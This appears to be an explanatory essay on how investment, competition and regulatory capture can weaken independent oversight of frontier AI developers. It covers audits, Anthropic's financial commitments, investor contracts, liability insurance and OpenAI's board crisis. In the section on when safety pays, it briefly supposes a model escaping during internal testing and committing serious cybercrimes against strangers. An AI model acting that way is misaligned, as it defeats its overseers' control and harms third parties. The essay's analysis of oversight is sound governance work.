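# Commercial Pressure and Independent Oversight of Generative AI

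## What is independent oversight of generative AI, and how could commercial pressure weaken it?

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or actions. Most run on large models trained on very large datasets. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier developers, and they spend enormous sums on chips, electricity and salaries to do it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft also trains models and is a major investor in OpenAI.

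Generative AI companies largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to use and sell. Independent oversight means that someone else checks those decisions. In the strict sense, it requires a body that the developer does not select, pay, restrict or silence, and whose findings can lead to action. Few arrangements in any industry fully meet this definition, so it is more useful to ask where and how far a given one falls short.

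### From training to release

A developer first chooses data, hardware and a design. The model is then pretrained, which can take months, by learning to predict the next piece of text, code or image across the whole dataset. In further rounds of training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. Much of the training against harmful requests happens in these rounds. Staff test the result for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, often while their colleagues already use the model for coding and research. The developer then releases the model through an app, through a paid connection for other firms' software, or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, and keeps changing the product after release.

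An outsider could look in at any of these points. During training there is security against theft to inspect, and the plan for testing. Before release there is the model itself, with the company's own test results. Afterwards anyone with an account can probe the public product, but that reveals less than one might hope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by nearly fifty researchers for outside audits of frontier developers, point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They also warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. (Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might audit it, so they have some stake in the conclusion that the world needs more auditing. The observation about public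 information seems right regardless.)

Internal use is the easiest stage to overlook. Mehta (2026) observes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that it often precedes release and involves the most capable versions, yet is among the least governed stages because most product rules take effect at release. Checks that begin at launch miss the period when only the company has the strongest model.

### Who does the checking

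A developer's own safety teams, security staff and board committee can see the most, because they can read internal messages and stop a test to ask the engineer what happened. But they also work for a company that wants to release its products. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

Outside evaluators bring a new perspective, whether the developer pays them or only invites them. Their testing is called third-party evaluation, and an audit is a stricter version that follows a structured process to check against a stated standard and ends in a formal finding. But "third-party" means only that the tester is a separate organisation. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the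 public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Public authorities include regulators, courts and government testing centres such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, CAISI. With developers' voluntary cooperation, these two centres have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But Mehta notes that CAISI has no power to compel reports of AI incidents or to enforce anything. Even a government body that is independent of a company can depend on that company's goodwill for access to its model.

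Mehta proposes a way to quantify this. It multiplies each tester's hours by one factor for independence and another for access: 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for the ability to retrain it, 0.4 for a connection with raised usage limits, and 0.2 for the ordinary public connection. These figures are uncalibrated placeholders. If an internal team with full access has an independence factor of 0.3, a hundred hours of its testing count as 30, while a hundred hours by a fully independent outsider using the public connection count as 20. Whether or not those weights are right, independence is of limited use without access.

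### Five questions to ask of any overseer

The comparison becomes easier with five questions that apply to any checker in any industry:

1. Who selects the overseer?
2. Who pays it?
3. What may it see?
4. Who controls publication of what it finds?
5. Who can act on its findings?

The audit of a listed company's accounts is a familiar case to test them on. In the United States, a committee of directors from outside management selects the auditor. The company pays the auditor, which is an obvious weakness, and economists have run experiments on how this affects auditors' honesty. The auditor may see the books and question staff, and the law forbids executives to mislead the auditor. The auditor writes its own opinion, and the company must publish it with the annual accounts. Investors can respond by selling their shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case.

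So the audit fails the question about pay and does tolerably on the rest. That was not always enough to prevent scandals. Arthur Andersen had every right to inspect the books of Enron and WorldCom, and audited both companies before they collapsed in accounting scandals. Congress's response in 2002 included creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They acknowledge that an AI audit also needs a meaningful set of standards to audit against, which accountants have had much longer to develop.

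Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, is a more mixed case. A founding member describes how it works in a Just Security essay, *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Meta chose many of the first members, though the Board now recruits its own. Meta is also the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. The Board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not. The author thinks the money has not compromised the Board's independence. A founding member could be expected to hold that view, but the essay still calls for funding from more than one source.

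### Where the pressure comes from

Commercial pressure can change the answer to any of the five questions, and it need not take the form of a threat.

Competition over release dates limits what overseers can see, since a tester with four days sees less than one with four weeks. It also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because a rival can spend less on checks and make similar safety claims, and customers may be unable to tell the difference. A company that needs more funding or another firm's data centres also has reason to avoid delays that might upset its investors or suppliers, and its safety staff may feel this pressure long before any outsider does.

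A developer that controls access can influence evaluators without saying anything, because a tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Hiring can work the same way. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz use a theoretical model to show why a firm may prefer to win over a regulator with the prospect of a well-paid job rather than a bribe. Bribes are secret, but a former official's good industry job is a public signal that the firm rewards officials who favor it, and regulators can respond to that signal without anyone striking a deal. The model explains incentives but does not show how often this happens in AI.

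Lobbying is the most visible channel. It includes appeals, threats, and useful but selective information. The last source of pressure is governments' own wish for growth. Mehta notes that CAISI's remit shifted in 2025 towards standards and innovation. A government may make such a change because companies asked for it, or because ministers and officials themselves want a strong domestic AI industry. The remedy would depend on the reason, even if the effect on oversight were the same.

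### Regulatory capture

Much of this worry draws on a theory from economics. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries seek to use the state's power to coerce, which no company has. Stigler listed four things they want from it: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Barriers are usually worth more to an industry than subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it.

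A democracy may adopt a policy that benefits an industry at the public's expense because small groups with a lot at stake are more likely to organise than large groups whose members each have little at stake. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. That loss was spread over the whole public, so few voters had a reason to study oil policy, while the refiners had a strong one.

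Stigler's main statistical example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were stricter where railroads ran short hauls, which is where trucks competed with them most. This pattern seems to reflect the railroads' influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay an innocent explanation, which is that long hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. Another of Stigler's examples is harder to explain without the railroads' influence. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

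Later writers widened the idea. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, covers revolving doors, informational lobbying and coercive pressure. It defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect state intervention, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies in charge of them. Under the broad definition, almost any successful lobbying would count as capture.

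In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on work by Thomas Metcalf to list three conditions that make AI regulation especially prone to capture. The technology changes fast. Companies know far more about it than regulators do, including how people use it. Resources are concentrated in a few firms that can afford lobbyists, lawyers and the scarce experts whom agencies struggle to hire. A regulator in that position asks the industry for help, and the industry tends to recommend rules that match what it already does.

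Dickinson's own example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure, and industry groups worked to soften the text instead of killing it. Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific legislation, takes this as a warning against writing such laws, but also concedes that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced the benefit of regulation but some benefit remains. Cases like California's are weak capture, which is a good reason to repair a rule but a poor reason to scrap it.

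*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes applying Stigler's account to AI. It argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that many other interests could sway a central AI regulator. This is a fair objection to the idea that incumbents want heavy regulation, but it is much weaker against the possibility that companies push for light regulation or none.

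### The pacing problem

Law also trails technology for reasons unrelated to influence, which scholars call the pacing problem. Before issuing a rule, an American agency has to consult the public, analyse costs and benefits, pass internal review and prepare for lawsuits. By the time it issues the rule, the product may have changed. A legislature that acts early has to guess how the technology will develop. Congress passed the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, when computer hacking was a novel and narrow threat. Courts later disagreed over whether the act made it a federal offence for an employee to break an office computer policy, and the Supreme Court settled the matter only in 2021.

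Dickinson concludes that broad standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, hold up better over time than detailed rules, and that courts can apply them to new situations. This is plausible for many harms but less so for oversight, because a lawsuit normally starts after someone has been harmed, and a general duty of care gives no outsider the right to examine a model before its release.

Law would lag behind a technology developing this fast even if no company lobbied, which is the pacing problem. A gap between deployment and rules therefore does not show that companies caused it, though they may have lengthened it.

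### Pressure and effect

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test for showing that pressure changed oversight by regulators. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, since the benefit could come from coincidence, official error or a rule that serves everyone.

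In a letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter shows that Olney expected the industry to capture its regulator, not that it did so, although generations of writers have quoted it as proof of capture.

Much of the evidence about commercial pressure on AI oversight, such as lobbying budgets, ownership stakes, job moves and confidential contracts, shows only that somebody had a motive and a means. Showing an effect requires a comparison of before and after, such as a draft clause that disappeared after a company's request, or a test that an evaluator cut short because the developer moved the launch. It also requires some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway.

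*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the theory that companies can control the information regulators receive through comments alone, by flooding them with technical material. However, it counted citations without tracing their effect on final rules, and public comments do not record what companies tell regulators in private meetings.

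Earlier research is mixed on how much comments affect final rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others that finds businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the instances where agencies cited a comment.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their high standard of proof may miss real cases, and the risk is surely greater where contracts are secret and the pressure works through unwritten expectations. A lack of proof that a developer improperly influenced its overseer is therefore weak evidence that it did not.

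## How does investment affect a developer's choices about safety?

A frontier developer has to order chips and data centres years before it knows how much its models will earn. Investors, cloud companies and chip makers provide the funding in return for shares, a guaranteed customer or some say over what the developer does. The developer's freedom to postpone a release then depends on the size of its bills and the terms of its contracts.

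### The sums involved

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed because it had to disclose its finances when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), surpassing the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, raised in June. Investors' expectations have risen quickly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a legal and economic analysis of insurance for AI developers, gives valuations from early 2025 of about $60 billion for Anthropic, $80 billion for xAI and $300 billion for OpenAI.

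Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to the cost of short-term computing capacity.

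Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from the profits of older businesses. Early in 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. A bad year in AI would not threaten either company's survival. That gives them more freedom than a start-up has to hold back a model, though their shareholders may still object.

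### Thirteen years of revenue

Anthropic has committed itself to growth through its planned spending on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document that a company files before selling shares, put these commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $67.2 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue.

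Anthropic's later amendments raised both figures. The amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is a little over 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, which would raise it to nearly 16 years of revenue.

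The ratio sounds alarming partly because it ignores when the bills arrive. The payment schedule is more informative:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Compared with annualised third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | 1.04 times |
| October 2026 to December 2030 (includes the row above) | $451.6 billion | about $106 billion | 1.6 times |
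| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion | 0.4 times |

Even the first year's commitments slightly exceed what Anthropic would earn that year if its revenue stayed flat, before paying any salaries. But Mowshowitz calculates that revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, which he considers disappointing. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring revenue to about $142 billion a year, well above the average annual commitments to 2030. The company also had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover the first year's commitments almost twice without any revenue.

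Anthropic can therefore withstand delaying a model by weeks or months, but a long slowdown would be much harder to bear. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) highlights the mismatch between these commitments and Anthropic's own customers, who can leave at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts to be sure it can pay its bills. If that is still true, Anthropic has some financial slack, although outsiders cannot check the forecasts.

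The nearest equivalent figure for OpenAI is older and less precise. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue above $20 billion by the end of the year. At that rate, the commitments equalled up to 70 years of revenue. However, some of the deals were only letters of intent, and CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. That is about 46 times its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Neither total is comparable with an obligation in a securities filing, and OpenAI's revenue has probably grown a great deal since. Still, both companies' plans only work if they sell far more AI than they were selling when they made the plans.

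### What the investors get

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. It supplied cash and computing capacity, and received a share of revenue, the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products and, for several years, the exclusive right to host OpenAI's work on its Azure cloud. The companies have since revised the terms more than once. Under the agreement they announced in October 2025, alongside OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft held a stake of about 27 per cent and kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply new capacity.

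Under that agreement, some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early. The companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such announcement. Microsoft's income depended on this judgement about what a model could do, and Microsoft did not leave it to the developer. People outside the contract have no equivalent right to have independent experts verify a developer's judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

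Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. They have little formal power over its decisions: Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Contracts filed with the statement give the two companies other leverage. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also caps its stake at 12 per cent.

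Chip makers have become lenders too. Broadcom, which leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, in effect IOUs, in place of rent. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so the debt on a 9 per cent note would double in just under eight years if Anthropic repaid none of it. Nvidia, by contrast, signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The following month, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI installs.

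These deals reward developers for growing on schedule. An investor with no vote can still influence a release date if a delay would make the developer miss a revenue target that unlocks the next payment. The strength of this effect depends on how demanding the targets are, but Anthropic blacked out Google's targets and Amazon's capacity figures, as securities law allows for confidential terms that a company considers immaterial to investors. Without those numbers, the contracts show that the developer has a motive to hurry, but not how strong it is.

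Anthropic has also given up business on principle. It refused to give the US military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has warned investors the dispute could put off other customers too. Investors still valued it at $1.5 trillion nine months later. Because this decision was about how customers may use a model, it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a whole model while racing its competitors. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that investors' money leaves no room for costly principles.

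One benefit of this investment for outsiders is disclosure. Anthropic had to publish its contracts to sell shares to the public, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors in such documents. But securities regulators focus on what an investor needs to know, which only partly overlaps with what a safety inspector would want to see.

### What the competition authorities found

Two competition authorities examined the partnerships before most of these contracts existed. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their deals. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report found that the cloud companies had gained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation,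 control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The cloud companies also received sensitive technical and business information that others could not get.

The staff worried that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change suppliers and could limit other firms' access to computing power and skilled engineers. The inquiry was a study, not an enforcement case, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from part of the report.

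Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could investigate the partnerships as mergers only if they met certain legal tests. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify, because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The Microsoft case took longest, from December 2023 to March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to investigate.

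In January 2025, while that case was open, the British government replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business as part of a push for economic growth. Critics saw this as a sign of industry influence. The appointment did put pressure on the regulator, but it is weak evidence that anyone changed the outcome of the Microsoft case. That ruling depended on a narrow legal question, and the CMA had already cleared the Amazon and Google deals under the previous chairman.

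The partnerships became less exclusive. Microsoft exchanged its exclusive hosting right for a right of first refusal in January 2025, the month of the FTC report, and gave that up in October. Regulators may have encouraged this, but OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft could supply seems enough to explain it.

Neither authority was asking about safety. A supplier can have too little influence to count as a merger partner and still have enough to make a developer reluctant to delay a release. More competition between cloud companies could help or harm safety, because a developer with several suppliers depends less on each of them but can also build faster.

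### When safety pays

Commerce may make AI safer, because businesses will not give important work to a system that makes things up. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. Trout observes that much safety work is hard to separate from work on ordinary product quality, and that unreliability has slowed the adoption of AI in high-stakes uses such as core banking. A developer that solved unreliability would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

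Investment also pays for safety research. Studying how advanced models behave requires advanced models and the computing power to run them, and few universities have either. The method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers came partly from safety research and later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so it served both safety and commercial aims.

Commercial incentives and safety diverge when the harm is rare or falls on people who are not customers. Trout classifies accidents by how often they happen and whom they harm. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice causes a small, frequent harm to the paying customer, and the developer quickly loses business. A model that escaped during internal testing and committed serious cybercrimes would harm strangers, but this may never happen. A developer that spends heavily to prevent the escape has nothing to show its customers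 for the money. Managers, who often stay in a post for only a few years, may never see the benefit either.

Research on such risks also benefits a developer's rivals, who can cheaply copy a method for controlling powerful models that the developer paid a lot to discover. A disaster at any one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so each company has an incentive to let the others pay to prevent one.

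Trout concludes that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its team for controlling future superhuman AI. In a survey, about 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This evidence fits the theory but is weak, because a company can disband a team for internal reasons, and researchers in any field might say that important work deserves more attention.

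### Who pays for safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the economics of ordinary, frequent AI errors. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. Each firm can then add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. When the AI model makes a mistake, only the firms face fines or lose reputation. The provider cares about safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

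A firm's cost of serving a customer is

c = a + b / S^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of errors when training is lacking, β is how quickly training reduces errors, and S is the total safety training behind the firm's version. That total is S = k + n^ρ. Here k is the training the firm adds, and n is the training the provider did for everyone. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because general training carries over imperfectly to a particular business.

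Each firm keeps adding training until one more unit would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target for total training, K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of a unit of training. The firm makes up any difference between K and what the provider has already supplied, so it trains less when the provider trains more.

An example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose 16 firms each have a target of K = 10, ρ is one half, training costs everyone the same, and the provider captures half the gains when it bargains over a flat subscription fee. The model then predicts that the provider will choose n = 16. Since the square root of 16 is 4, each firm adds 6 units to reach its target. The provider and the firms together pay for 111 units of training (the first of the provider's 16 is a free baseline). If the provider had chosen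 n = 64, each firm would have needed only 2 more units, and the products would have been just as safe for a total of 95.

The provider stops at 16 because it pays the whole cost of each extra unit but collects only half of the savings. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each one bargains alone and has no reason to pay for a benefit to fifteen competitors. In this example, this collective-action gap wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the firms make up the shortfall themselves. In cases where the provider does so much that firms add nothing, the same weak incentive can leave the final product less safe than it would be if everyone coordinated.

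Competition among the firms, by contrast, leads each to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, since a safer firm takes customers from its rivals. But tougher competition also shrinks profits, which leaves less money for safety to protect, so more competition does not always mean more safety.

In the example, an auditor who required the provider to reach n = 64 would save money but leave the products exactly as safe as before, because firms would cut their own training. Requiring n = 144 would raise the total from 10 to 12. Tsoy finds that a minimum on either the provider or the finished products does not reduce total safety investment, but that a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents also raise each firm's target. When β = 1, quadrupling b doubles it. By contrast, in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari,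 weak regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition between firms.

The result is useful for regulating chatbots that make mistakes such as misquoting refund policies. It is much less useful for frontier risks, which Tsoy deliberately leaves out. The main version of Tsoy's model has a single provider, so it does not cover a race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. It also assumes perfect enforcement, with a properly designed audit and large enough fines. An auditor who depends on the developer for access and payment might struggle to provide that.

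### Harms larger than a firm can pay for

Liability is supposed to give companies a reason to prevent injuries that their customers do not press them to prevent. A company that must compensate everyone it injures has a reason to protect even strangers. This argument fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns, in which case lawyers call the company judgment-proof.

A developer with assets of $20 billion might have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss would be $200 million a year. It would turn down a precaution that removed the danger entirely for $500 million a year, although the precaution would be worth twice its price to society.

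Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. An insurer that covered the next $20 billion of damage would charge at least $200 million a year, and could waive the charge if the developer took the precaution. The developer would have $400 million a year at stake instead of $200 million. That is still not enough in this example, and a larger policy may not exist. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

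Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and says the company did not fund the research, was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all absorb a $20 billion judgment. In 2025, several start-ups probably could not have done so. It was uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, and they might have had to raise the money. Anthropic has since come to hold $131 billion, more than six times that amount. A larger catastrophe would still exceed what Anthropic could pay, and victims might have to compete for the remaining money with cloud and chip suppliers, to whom it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars.

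Trout thinks the race for market share, the spillover of research and overconfidence affect the biggest developers more than whether they have money set aside for accidents. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for that purpose. An insurer might still help, because it does not win customers by releasing a model first. It can inspect a developer's practices, charge more for risky ones, refuse cover, and fund research that benefits all its clients. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and Trout cites research on oil drilling in which compulsory insurance improved environmental outcomes.

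Insurance has a mixed record as a substitute for regulation. Clients can become less careful when an insurer will pay for their losses. Insurers competing for business have underpriced risks, and some have encouraged clients to comply only on paper or to conceal damaging information. AI catastrophes are also unusually hard to price because there are no past claims to learn from.

The market is also unlikely to solve this alone. Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the small harms seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. The same policies typically exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. More insurers are adding exclusions for AI. Existing cover is therefore weakest where customers do not already demand safety. A company that expects bankruptcy to cap its losses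 has little reason to buy more cover.

Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, through a single specialised insurer. Governments would also forbid them to use an insurer that one of them owns outright. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to want the others inspected. The insurer would not be strictly independent, since the developers would own and pay it. It could still be a tougher overseer than an evaluator that a developer invites in, because a developer that refused its conditions could lose the cover it needs to operate.

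## Can a company's legal structure protect safety from its investors?

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Investors with enough votes can therefore replace the people in charge if they think the company is too cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to prevent this by letting someone other than the investors choose most or all of the directors.

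### OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could give investors and employees a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

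On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Within five days, Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board.

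The board gave way even though nobody had legally overruled it. It did so because OpenAI was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft had the money, the computing capacity and the rights to OpenAI's technology that it needed to hire them.

Employees also had a financial motive. Many held stakes in the subsidiary and were about to sell some of them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. But this doesn't show that money decided the matter, since many employees admired Altman and the board told them almost nothing about its reasons for firing him. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the letter.

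It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, another of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other complaints. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI chose and paid to investigate, blamed a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

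### Exit agreements

Equity could also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he estimated that his equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

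Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could have deterred former staff from giving warnings, and nobody can know how many they withheld.

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. One of its founders acknowledged this in July 2024, said the company was removing the terms, and told those who had signed that they were free to raise safety concerns.

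### What the attorneys general obtained

Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's restructuring effort, according to the Associated Press story in Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Investors had a direct interest in a restructuring. Under SoftBank's terms, a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

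But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities. Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. This is unusually good evidence that an overseer changed an outcome, because the company had published its earlier plan and had a strong financial reason to carry it out. (Former employees and other critics had campaigned against the plan too, so the officials may not deserve all the credit.)

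OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. Its subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The recapitalisation also removed the caps on profits. The foundation gave up its claim to everything above those caps in exchange for its shares and a right to more if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years.

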